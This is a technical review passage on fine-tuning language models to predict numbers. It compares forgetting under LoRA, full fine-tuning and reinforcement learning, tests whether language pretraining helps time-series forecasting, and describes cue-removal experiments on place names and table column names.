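Biderman and colleagues also compared how much a model forgets under LoRA and under full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or question-and-answer pairs. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully trained model scored 0.545 on these older abilities and LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.617. But the fully trained model had learned more. It solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems at its best, against 22.4% for LoRA. A model that changes less will forget less, so the comparison is most informative where both methods learned the same amount. With the code questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full training on the programming problems, at about 50%, and forgot less. In mathematics,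 LoRA at this rank forgot almost as much as full training, and full training balanced learning and forgetting better on the question-and-answer data.

Forgetting was lowest with mathematical web pages, which are mostly English sentences. Fine-tuning data for a density model pairs ordinary addresses with bare numbers, so its inputs resemble pretraining text much more than its outputs do. None of these experiments used bare numbers as targets.

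Later comparisons disagree. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained RoBERTa on several tasks in a row. Forgetting was 24.2% with full training and 1.7% with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, at 59.3% against 64.8%.

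*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared full training and LoRA with the amount learned more closely matched. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 new answers with either method, but forgot 188 old ones with full training and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it forgot slightly more with LoRA (286) than with full training (264). *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on clinical guidelines and found a clearer disadvantage for LoRA. Full training lowered the average score on unrelated tests by 1.9 points with less training data and 4.7 with more. LoRA lowered it by 6.0 points in one comparison and also learned less.

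Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers tune the methods. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that introduced methods of this family. Only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and the main method it was compared with, and only seven clearly chose the learning rate separately for each. Li and colleagues also tuned six such methods individually on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured forgetting by how much worse the models predicted Wikipedia text. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. The six methods did not include full fine-tuning.

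Li and colleagues also split each weight matrix into components, ordered by how strongly the pretrained matrix amplified them, and reset some of them to their original values. Resetting the strongest components undid the most forgetting on average for all six methods, possibly because many different inputs use those components, so changing them affects many other things the model does.

LoRA usually seems to reduce forgetting at moderate learning rates, partly because it learns less, but this is not guaranteed. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) measured substantial forgetting with plain LoRA and regained about four percentage points by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data.

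### Reinforcement learning and distance from the original model

How much a model forgets also depends on the answers it trains on. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that someone supplies, while the reinforcement learning described earlier rewards answers the model wrote itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on a robot-control model and on Qwen 2.5 3B, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on six unrelated language tests stayed nearly unchanged after reinforcement learning but fell after supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

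The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability for an answer y, and q(y) is the fine-tuned model's. The value is zero if the two models agree and grows as they diverge. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, and the size of the activation changes for 52% to 55%. This fits the overlap argument that a large change can be harmless if it points in a direction that older abilities don't use.

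An example with digits shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the original model. Suppose the original model gives "7" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.3 and all other answers 0.1, and the engineer accepts either 7 or 8. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. If the supplied labels always say "8", supervised training moves all the probability to "8". The proof in the paper uses the KL divergence with the two models' roles exchanged. By that measure, reinforcement learning changes the model by 0.11 and supervised training changes it by 1.20.

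The benefit comes from this closeness and does not require reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that stayed closest to the original model, and supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They give no mechanism for why a larger divergence on the new task should harm performance on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the divergence on the old task to bound the change in that task's score. For a test scored from 0 to 1, the average score can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1. This bound doesn't explain why divergence on the new task also helps predict forgetting.

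Other studies support the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, but their evidence that KL divergence explains the difference is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model learned faster with supervised training than with reinforcement learning, but more of the attention heads that its earlier abilities relied on were disrupted, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict the forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that several publicly available models trained with reinforcement learning had a negligible loss in their ability to follow instructions. In *Robust Policy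 Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), scores for helpfulness and safety fell as KL divergence grew, and larger models lost less.

Two theoretical papers offer reasons for the difference. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats the old and new behaviours as two clusters of outputs. Supervised training on new data alone moves all the probability to the new cluster. The form of reinforcement learning analysed in the paper includes the old behaviour in its target, and it disturbs the old cluster only through the small overlap between the two. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a linear model that even correct labels can cause forgetting, because they also contain arbitrary choices of style, and fitting those choices shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

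These results apply only partly to models that predict numbers. If exactly one digit string counts as correct, both methods train the model toward the same output, and reinforcement learning has little room to keep the model close to the original. It has more room if nearby values also earn reward, or if the model reasons in text first and can reach the same number in many ways. A scalar head produces no probabilities over tokens, so this measure of distance doesn't apply unless the engineer keeps the old head for comparison.

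### Traces on unrelated text

Training on a narrow task often leaves a mark on how a model processes unrelated text, so even inputs with little overlap can be affected. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models built on language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracted the original's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They then translated the average difference into the tokens it most resembled.

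One of the models was a Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned only on number sequences of a kind known to instil a preference for cats. On web text unrelated to numbers or animals, the tokens recovered from the activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that received such results and could put five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. An agent with fifty prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

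Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common, so the model can lower its loss by adding the same vector to its hidden states for every input. The interference formula allows for this, because if every input to a layer contains a shared component m, the overlap x · x′ includes the term m · m even when the two texts have nothing else in common. A density dataset has an obvious shared feature, since every correct answer is a number between 0.0 and 9.9.

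To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state along the trace with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in Qwen and Llama, so the trace had been making those predictions somewhat worse. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing its hidden states along any direction disrupted the model.

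These findings show that fine-tuning can change how a model processes unrelated inputs, but they do not show that the models lost facts. Adding a vector to every hidden state can leave the information already there intact, and the study did not test whether the models could still answer questions they had answered before. The effect also seems specific to narrow data, since broad training for chat left few or no traces.

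Adding ordinary web text to the training data weakened the traces considerably, even with only 4,000 web texts alongside 40,000 fine-tuning documents. In the Llama model the traces fell to the background level, but the model also learned less of what it was supposed to learn. The clinical study above found a similar trade-off when half of its training data was general web text. On the smaller of its two datasets, the mixture preserved about half a point more on unrelated tests but lowered accuracy somewhat on the clinical ones. A model that writes digits can train on such a mixture with its usual loss, but with a scalar head the engineer has to keep the old token head and train with both losses.

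## Testing whether language pretraining helps with purely numerical data

Hourly electricity readings contain no place names or descriptions of objects. If a pretrained language model forecasts them better than a network without pretraining, knowledge of the world is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers can therefore use purely numerical data to measure the other benefits of pretraining. An engineer has to account for those benefits before attributing an improvement in a density model to knowledge of cities.

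### What each control isolates

A forecaster built on a language model usually has three parts: an encoder that turns short stretches of the series into vectors, the language model itself, and an output layer that computes the forecast. Any of them may be responsible for good forecasts. To test whether the language model contributes, researchers replace it with something else, retrain the other parts and compare the errors.

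| Replacement for the pretrained model | What a win for the pretrained model means |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the encoder feeds the output layer directly) | The language model adds something, through its pretraining or just its extra layers |
| One small block, trained from random weights | The task needs more than a little trained attention |
| The same network with random weights, all trained | Pretrained weights are a better starting point than random ones |
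| The same network with random weights, frozen | Pretrained layers produce more useful features than random layers |

A frozen random network is the weakest baseline, because its layers can scramble the encoder's vectors and training doesn't change those layers. A pretrained network can outperform it and still do worse than using no language model. Training the random network makes the comparison fairer, but the result then depends on how long training lasts. With enough data, the random network may learn whatever pretraining supplied, so researchers have to compare how fast the networks learn as well as their final error.

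Researchers can narrow down which aspect of pretraining helped by giving the random weights the same average and spread as the pretrained ones, or by pretraining on a different kind of text.

### A frozen GPT-2 on bits, images and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) reported the first widely discussed experiment of this kind in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the vectors that mark each token's position, and the normalization parameters that rescale the vectors between layers. For one image task, these trained parameters made up 0.086% of the network's weights.

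None of the tasks involved language. In one, the network received five long strings of bits and had to restore one of them from a copy with about half the bits hidden. In others, it evaluated nested list operations such as the maximum of several numbers, recognized images cut into small patches, or classified proteins by their folded shape. The table gives test accuracy in percent for four frozen networks, including one pretrained only on the bit-string task.

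| Task | Pretrained on language | Random, matched average and spread | Random, default | Pretrained on bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a bit string | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| List operations | 38.4 | 37.4 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 97.8 |
| Colour photographs | 68.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| Grey photographs, pixel by pixel | 38.6 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
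| Protein folds | 12.7 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

Language pretraining beat the default random weights on all six tasks. But giving the random weights the same average and spread as the pretrained ones removed the whole difference on bit strings and most of it on list operations and handwritten digits, so much of the apparent benefit of language on these tasks came from weights of a suitable size. On photographs, the matched random weights did worse than the default ones, so something in the arrangement of the pretrained weights must have helped.

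Training a few parameters can also close much of the gap between a frozen random network and a pretrained one. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer, a twelve-layer pretrained network scored 33% on list operations and a twelve-layer random network scored 17%. When they also trained the normalization parameters, the scores were 38% and 35% with only six layers. The size of the gap therefore depends on details that have little to do with pretraining, such as which parameters are trained.

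On a seventh task, combining two short bit strings, both networks reached 100% accuracy, but the random one needed about 40 times as many training steps, a difference that final accuracy alone would not show. The language-pretrained network learned two to four times faster on four other tasks, and no faster on colour photographs and proteins.

### Changing the text used for pretraining

If facts in the pretraining text helped with tasks like these, text without facts should help less. Madasu and Srivastava tested this in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022), using 19 tasks such as finding the median of a list, recognizing a palindrome and counting the letters in a string. They trained several networks, including versions of BERT, on up to 10,000 examples per task, starting from either pretrained or random weights.

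The pretrained networks did better on most tasks. Networks that started from random weights never learned to recognize palindromes or anagrams, even with all the examples. On a few simple tasks, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the random networks did better when examples were scarce. A network with 110 million random weights may be too large for 10,000 examples, so the researchers also trained smaller ones. Medium-sized networks did better than the full-sized random one but still much worse than the pretrained model.

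The researchers then pretrained BERT from scratch on short English sentences. With 10,000 examples per task, it averaged 91% on six representative tasks, against 64% without pretraining. Shuffling the words within each pretraining sentence lowered the average only to 89%, but shuffled sentences keep some factual content because "Paris" still appears in the same sentence as "France". In a stricter test, the researchers drew English words at random with equal probability, which leaves no facts in the text, and BERT still reached 85%. When they replaced the English words with invented three-letter strings, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that pretraining had helped because real words contain recurring parts, which is plausible for tasks that mostly concern letters in strings.

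The published numbers need some caution because some of them are duplicated. In the BERT results, the columns for Chinese text, multilingual text and one kind of randomly drawn text are identical at every training size. The BERT columns for random English words and invented words reappear unchanged in the results for a different network, DeBERTa. The comparison of ordinary and shuffled sentences has no duplicates, and DeBERTa did slightly better after shuffling, at 89% against 87%. The evidence that word order was unnecessary is therefore firmer than the exact figures for random words.

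### Removing the language model from a forecaster

Time series are a more practical test, because companies and public agencies need forecasts of demand, traffic and illness. By 2024, several research groups had built forecasters around language models and reported good results. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested the components of three of these systems. Time-LLM uses a frozen Llama, CALF adds LoRA matrices to GPT-2, and OneFitsAll trains GPT-2's position and normalization parameters, much as Lu and colleagues had done.

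For each system, the researchers built three simplified versions. One had no language model, one replaced it with a single attention layer, and one replaced it with a single transformer layer, which has both attention and a feed-forward block. They compared average error on 13 datasets using two error measures, giving 26 comparisons per system. The best simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

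These counts favor the simplified versions because each comparison included three of them. If all four versions were equally good, one of the simplified three would come first about three quarters of the time, or in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons. The result for OneFitsAll is therefore what we would expect if the language model made no difference. Time-LLM is the only method for which the counts are strong evidence that the language model made forecasts worse. Time-LLM also took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data, compared with about two minutes for the simplified versions.

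Tan and colleagues also tested CALF with a GPT-2 trained from random weights, using eight datasets and the same two measures. This version had the lowest error in 8 of the 16 comparisons, the pretrained model without further training in 5, and the pretrained model with LoRA in 3. Most of the differences were tiny, and training changed all the weights of the random network but only the LoRA matrices of the pretrained one. The test therefore shows that full training can make up for missing pretraining on these datasets, but it doesn't show that pretraining is harmful.

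The researchers shuffled the input series to test whether the language models made special use of the order of the readings. Shuffling hourly readings from electricity transformers raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of its simplified versions by 50% to 56%. Shuffling weekly influenza figures raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and that of the simplified versions by 73% to 77%. Time-LLM apparently relied more than the simplified versions did on the order of the influenza figures, but it still forecast them less accurately than the versions with a small trained block.

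Language pretraining did not help Time-LLM or CALF when training data was scarce, though it might have had more room to help there. With only 10% of the data, Time-LLM performed about as well as its version without a language model, and CALF did worse than its own version without one in 12 of 14 comparisons. The encoder did help, since one that cuts the series into short patches, followed by a single attention layer, came close to the accuracy of the full systems.

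In all these experiments, each forecaster was trained and tested on the same dataset. The results are strong evidence that these three systems did not need language pretraining in that setting. They are weaker evidence about forecasting an unfamiliar kind of series, where a small network has no examples to learn from.

### Training on many datasets and testing on new ones

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) objected to this restriction in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained forecasters based on GPT-2 on 55 datasets together, then tested them on later or otherwise reserved data from 10 of those datasets and on 7 datasets absent from training. The full collection held about 8 billion readings.

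The experiments used two designs. In the frozen design, a trained encoder translates the series into combinations of GPT-2's word vectors, and GPT-2's weights stay fixed. In the trained design, fine-tuning also adjusts those weights. The table counts the datasets on which the first-named version had the lower mean squared error, based on the published averages. Counting by mean absolute error instead changes no entry by more than one.

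| Comparison | 10 familiar datasets | 7 new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: pretrained against random | 10 | 7 |
| Frozen: pretrained against no language model | 6 | 6 |
| Frozen: random against no language model | 1 | 1 |
| Trained: pretrained against random | 7 | 5 |
| Trained: random against no language model | 8 | 7 |

The perfect record in the top row is weaker evidence for pretraining than it looks, because the frozen random network did worse than having no language model on nearly every dataset. On NASDAQ share prices, for example, the frozen pretrained model had an error of 0.735, the frozen random one 1.955, and the version without a language model 1.854. Once the researchers trained the weights, the pretrained model had an error of 0.749 and the random one 0.793, a difference of only 6%.

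Compared with using no language model, adding the frozen pretrained layers helped about half the time on familiar data, which roughly agrees with Tan and colleagues. On new data, it helped on six of seven datasets.

Comparing the trained networks is the best test of pretraining itself, because both have the same architecture and both can adapt. The pretrained network had the lower error on 12 of the 17 datasets. If pretraining made no difference and the datasets were independent, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 7% of the time, and several of the datasets are closely related, which weakens the evidence further. The sizes of the differences favour pretraining more clearly, since it lowered the error by as much as 27%, on wind data, and never raised it by more than 9%. The bottom row also shows that the transformer layers are useful without pretraining, as long as they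 are trained on the task.

Pretraining tended to help most where the character of a series changed over time, as it does with exchange rates. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this with artificial series in which they controlled the amount of change. They also trained a small component, a router, to send each piece of a series either through the language model or around it. In the frozen design, the router sent between 65% and 84% of the pieces from new datasets through the pretrained model, compared with 14% to 26% through the randomly initialized one. In the trained design, the two ranges overlapped almost completely, which again suggests that freezing exaggerates the contrast.

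However, each series came with a text prompt containing the dataset's identifier, background information and summary statistics, so the inputs were not purely numerical. Leaving out the prompts made the forecasts noticeably worse, especially on new datasets. Some of the benefit of pretraining may therefore have come from the model's ability to use a description of the data. Replacing GPT-2 with the much newer and more capable Qwen3 did not consistently improve the results.

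Forecasts for new places raise the same problem of attribution. In *LLMODE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached a frozen Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, to an encoder for readings that arrive at irregular times. They then forecast taxi trips, bicycle trips and crime in 80 regions of New York excluded from training. On average, their errors were 11.4% lower than those of the best of 11 other methods on each measure. For bicycle trips, the mean absolute error was 0.0745, compared with 0.0765 for a method without a language model.

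But LLMODE also has a different encoder and compresses the readings differently, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Vicuna caused the improvement. Testing that would require keeping the other parts the same and either replacing Vicuna with a transformer trained from scratch or removing it. Results from other systems in the same test show that using a language model doesn't guarantee good forecasts. For example, GPT4TS, also called OneFitsAll, had a mean absolute error of 0.1017 on bicycle trips.

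### How pretraining speeds up learning

Tracking the errors during training helps explain the disagreement. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) tracked them for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. The inputs contained no text. They rescaled each series, divided the range from −5 to 5 into 1,024 equal bins, and assigned each bin to one of the first 1,024 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model received 512 readings as tokens and learned to predict a distribution over the bins for the next reading. The training data came from 152 datasets in GiftEval, a public collection.

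The researchers measured the benefit as effective data transfer. They chose an error level and divided the number of training steps a randomly initialized network needed to reach it by the number the pretrained network needed. If the randomly initialized network takes 680 steps and the pretrained one takes 100, the value is 6.8. In every comparison, all the weights of the randomly initialized network were trained.

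| Weights trained in the pretrained model | Effective data transfer |
|---|---|
| All | 6.8 |
| LoRA on attention | 5.2 |
| LoRA on attention, plus input and output layers | 3.4 |
| Input and output layers only | 2.3 |

Even with its middle layers frozen, the pretrained model learned more than twice as fast as a randomly initialized model with all its layers trained. Applying LoRA to attention preserved most of the benefit, consistent with the earlier evidence that a small update can be enough. In the LoRA version, the tokens that stood for bins kept their vectors from text pretraining.

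By step 4,096, however, the pretrained and random networks had reached similar errors. Pretraining sped up training, so its benefit was large early on but had almost disappeared by the end. Comparing networks at different points in training could explain part of the dispute, though not the differences that Qiu and colleagues found on new datasets after training. Roger and colleagues tested on held-out data from the same collection they used for training, so their result does not show whether a random network would also catch up on an unfamiliar kind of series.

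The early benefit of pretraining also depended on how far ahead the model had to forecast. After 128 steps of full training, the error on one-step forecasts was 49.5 for the pretrained network and 151.8 for the random one, measured by a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. On 64-step forecasts, the errors were 119.0 and 168.9. When the researchers trained only the input and output layers, the pretrained and random networks had nearly equal errors on 64-step forecasts, at 141.5 and 141.3. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had lower errors than any of these networks at that stage, with 11.9 on one-step forecasts and 116.6 on 64-step forecasts.

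To explain the faster start, the researchers compared the gradients from different series. By the same rule as for forgetting, a training step on one series also lowers the error on another if their gradients are aligned. In the pretrained network, the gradients for 32 series were aligned from the first step. In the random network, they were nearly unrelated until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error began to fall only then. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of learned structure from that of the weights' statistics. The distinction matters because the GPT-2 experiments with matched random weights show that a suitable weight size alone can remove much of a random network's disadvantage.

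### Time-series shapes in the activations of text

Roger and colleagues also looked for structure that existed before any training on numbers. They passed 1,920 passages of Wikipedia text, each 512 tokens long, through the original model. For each token, they joined the hidden states from all 28 layers into one vector of 28,672 numbers and converted it to a single value with the linear formula of a scalar head, using the same weights for all tokens. Each passage became a series of 512 values. They trained the weights to bring each of these series close to the most similar series in a sample of real ones, and added a penalty when different passages produced similar patterns of fluctuation. They did not specify which passage should match which real series.

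The researchers matched each passage to the nearest of 10,000 real series, and the matches included 686 different series. That number fell to 54 when the network had random weights, and to 4 when it had pretrained weights but received random tokens instead of sentences. Varied and realistic shapes apparently required both pretraining and meaningful text.

The figure of 54 conflicts with a table in the paper's appendix, which lists results for up to 200 different matches with random weights. Whichever count is correct, the same table gives a mean squared error for the best 54 distinct matches of 0.350 with pretrained weights and 0.721 with random ones.

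The typical match was loose, though. The average error on passages not used for training was 0.72, even though each match was the nearest of 10,000 candidates. Both series have an average of zero and a variance of one, so their mean squared error equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. An error of 0.72 therefore means a correlation of 0.64.

The researchers then used these text-based series to forecast. They took the first 256 readings of a real series, found the Wikipedia passage whose projected values fitted them best, and used the values from the rest of that passage as the forecast. Over 500 series, the mean squared error was 1.91, against 2.27 for repeating the last reading. But the text-based forecast was better in only 37% of cases. Its average error was lower because it sometimes predicted a large change, which a constant forecast cannot do. Repeating the last reading is a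 very simple method, and the test does not show how well series from a random network would have done. The result is suggestive evidence that the order of the values carries over, but it does not justify forecasting this way.

### What fine-tuning did to the representation of text

The same study measured how fine-tuning changed the variety of the hidden states. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary:

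effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. The value is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and 1 if one direction has all of it.

For time-series inputs, the average over layers fell from about 50 to 27 in the pretrained network. In the random network, it fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps. The pretrained network's middle layers gained variety while its early and late layers lost it. The researchers interpret this as reuse of structure the middle layers already had.

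For Wikipedia text, the effective rank fell from about 165 to 25, and the model became much worse at predicting text. Language pretraining helped the model learn to forecast, but the model lost much of its language ability in the process. The choice of tokens may explain part of this loss. The first entries in a vocabulary like Qwen's are typically single characters and very common word fragments, and full fine-tuning turned their vectors into labels for numerical bins. Sentences containing those fragments would then reach the later layers distorted. Effective rank also does not show which facts survived.

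### Whether structure or meaning transfers

Roger and colleagues conclude that what transfers from language to time series is geometric rather than semantic. On this view, text contains repetition, trends and sudden changes, and pretraining arranges the hidden states so that they can follow such patterns. Fine-tuning then connects the numbers to that arrangement. This would explain why the model benefited from pretraining even though its inputs had no labels for what the numbers represented. Networks that started from pretrained weights and from random weights also ended with similar relations among their hidden states when they processed artificial waves, so any network seems to learn this structure from time series.

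However, the experiment could hardly have found semantic transfer, because the model saw rescaled bin numbers without a label, unit or place name and had no clear way to connect a series with anything it had learned about electricity or rainfall. The results support the claim that structure can transfer without meaning, but not the stronger claim that meaning would contribute nothing if the input identified its subject.

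The researchers also found features that were active for both time series and Wikipedia text, which makes the distinction less sharp. One responded to volatile series with abrupt changes and to accounts of tropical cyclones. Another responded to isolated spikes and to naval battles described with exact times. These features could reflect a shared idea of turbulence or sudden events, or the style of such passages, which are full of dates and measurements. The paper presents them as the clearest examples, so they don't show how common such links are. The study also covers only one small model and one way of dividing values into bins.

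### Predicting how much memory a program uses

Pretraining might help more when the task is to predict a number from a computer program rather than from a purely numerical series of readings, because a program is text that resembles part of a language model's pretraining data. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict, among other things, how much memory a program needs. They used T5Gemma, a Google model in which an encoder network processes the input and a decoder network writes the output. They kept the pretrained encoder frozen and trained the decoder, starting from either pretrained or random weights.

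Pretraining the decoder helped when it wrote numbers in ordinary text tokens, but not when it used special tokens for the sign, exponent and digits. With text tokens, the rank correlation between predicted and actual memory use on 1,024 programs was 0.698 for the pretrained decoder and 0.654 for the randomly initialized one. With special tokens, both did better, at 0.744 and 0.747 respectively. Pretraining probably did not help there because the special tokens were new to the decoder, so its experience with written numbers no longer applied.

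The frozen encoder was pretrained in all four cases, so the comparison tests only the effect of knowing how to write a number, which the decoder can relearn from examples. It does not show how much the encoder's knowledge of programs contributed. Akhauri and colleagues also report that models learned faster with a pretrained encoder. That benefit could come from the encoder's knowledge of what commands mean, but Roger and colleagues also found a faster start with inputs that had no meaning.

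## Testing whether facts about the world reach the numbers

The series in the last section were mostly unlabelled, so they showed little about whether facts about the world affect the model's numbers. Testing this requires an input that refers to something in the world and a way to change that reference without changing the rest of the input.

### Removing or swapping the cue

The earlier swap of Lyon for a mountain village is a cue-removal test. The cue is the part of the input that identifies the subject, such as a place name, an object's name or a chemical formula. The fine-tuning data must not contain the fact being tested, and the output must change when the researcher removes or swaps the cue.

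Meeting the first condition takes more than leaving out a single city. Leaving Lyon out of the fine-tuning data achieves little if the data include Villeurbanne, the dense city next door, because addresses in the two cities share a region and many of the same nearby places. A careful experimenter would leave out all of France.

Suppose an engineer has done this and tests the density model on 200 French towns. Each prompt gives the town's name and a list of nearby places with their distances. One version of the test replaces all the names with codes such as P17. Another keeps each town's distances but uses the names from a different town's prompt. The errors below are invented, and each is the average difference between the model's answer and the correct value on the scale from 0.0 to 9.9.

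| Names in the test prompt | Average error (invented) |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.9 |
| Codes | 1.5 |
| Shuffled | 2.2 |

If the towns were spread evenly over the scale, always answering with the midpoint would give an error of about 2.5. The model with codes does better than that, so it uses information from the distances and whatever else remains in the prompt. Compared with codes, real names lower the error by 0.6, which suggests that the names add information. Shuffled names raise it by 0.7, because false names pull the answers away from what the distances support. A model that ignored names would have the same error in all three rows.

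The rise in error with shuffled names is better evidence than the rise with codes, because codes are unfamiliar input that could confuse the model, while shuffled prompts contain the same kinds of words as real ones. The engineer can check for this confusion by fine-tuning a second model on coded prompts from the start. If its error also came to 0.9, training on the distances could replace whatever the names contributed. Codes may also not hide a city's location, since a model trained on enough distances can work it out.

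The engineer should shuffle the names only at test time. If the engineer also shuffled them during fine-tuning, the model would learn to ignore them, and the engineer could not tell from an unchanged error what knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

### Column names in a table

In *LIFT*, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind on tables of data. They turned each row into a sentence and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open model GPT-J to complete it, keeping the usual head and loss. For a flower, the sentence could mention sepal length and petal width by name, or call them x1 and x2. The column names are the cue, because a model that has read about irises might know which measurements distinguish the species.

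They compared GPT-3's accuracy on four tasks with correct column names, no names, and names shuffled among the columns. All four were classification tasks, so the model chose a category instead of estimating a quantity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged where there were two prompt designs.

| Task | Most common class | No names | Shuffled names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice (CMC) | 42.7 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
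| Teaching ratings (TAE) | 35.5 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| Vehicle type (Vehicle) | 25.9 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Credit risk (German) | 70.0 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 73.2 |

Correct column names gave the best average on three of the four tasks, but most of the gaps are no larger than the reported spreads, which ran from 5 to 9 points for the teaching ratings. The difference is clearest on the vehicle task, at 5.6 points between correct and shuffled names, with spreads of 2 to 5 points. For credit risk, shuffled names did better than no names, which an understanding of the columns can't explain. Dinh and colleagues call the drop after shuffling significant, but these figures support a small effect at most.

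The design also makes the shuffled result hard to interpret. Each model was trained and tested with the same wrong names, so it could have learned what each misnamed column really measured. Even a model that understood the names could have recovered from the shuffling this way.

The random-initialization control produced much larger gaps, but they are weak evidence that the model used facts about the world. On artificial clusters of points with four equally common classes, the pretrained GPT-J reached 96.2% accuracy and the randomly initialized one 25.7%, which is about chance level. World knowledge could not have helped there, because the points don't represent anything real. On a wine dataset, the randomly initialized network scored 22.2%, below the 38.9% it would have scored by always naming the most common class, so it had not learned the task. A GPT-J further trained on gibberish still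 reached 96.4% on the clusters and 84.3% on wine, where the ordinary version reached 93.5%.

### Place names and map context

In their density experiments, Manvi and colleagues came closer to testing whether facts reach the numbers, because they systematically removed parts of the prompt. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 locations around the world and compared the predicted densities with the true ones using r², the squared correlation between them. An r² of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

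| Prompt contains | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, address, nearby places | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Address and nearby places | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Nearby places only | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Address only | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Coordinates alone were useless to two of the models and of little use to the third, even though they identify a place exactly. When the prompt also contained the address and nearby places, removing the coordinates made almost no difference to the two larger models. These results would be expected if the models retrieve their knowledge of a place through its name.

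But the list of nearby places includes distances, and a model can estimate density from those alone. In the address-only row, which gives the model no distances, GPT-3.5 reached 0.57. The model may still have learned from the 1,000 training examples which countries or cities tend to be crowded.

Comparisons with ordinary statistical models address that worry. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.32 with the coordinates, distances and directions. Adding the address and place names, as word vectors learned only from the task's own data, raised this to 0.34, so the names helped very little when the model had to learn their meaning from 1,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had the same information in its prompt and reached 0.73, so most of its advantage must come from pretraining. Some of that advantage could still reflect general skill with text, such as recognizing that "Building"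 and "Avenue" suggest a city.

The advantage was largest when there was little training data. After fine-tuning on only 100 American ZIP codes, GPT-3.5 predicted home values with an r² of 0.74. The best method without pretraining, which averaged the home values of the five nearest training locations, reached 0.40. The benefit of pretraining varied between models, however, with Llama 2 reaching 0.43 on this task and RoBERTa 0.00.

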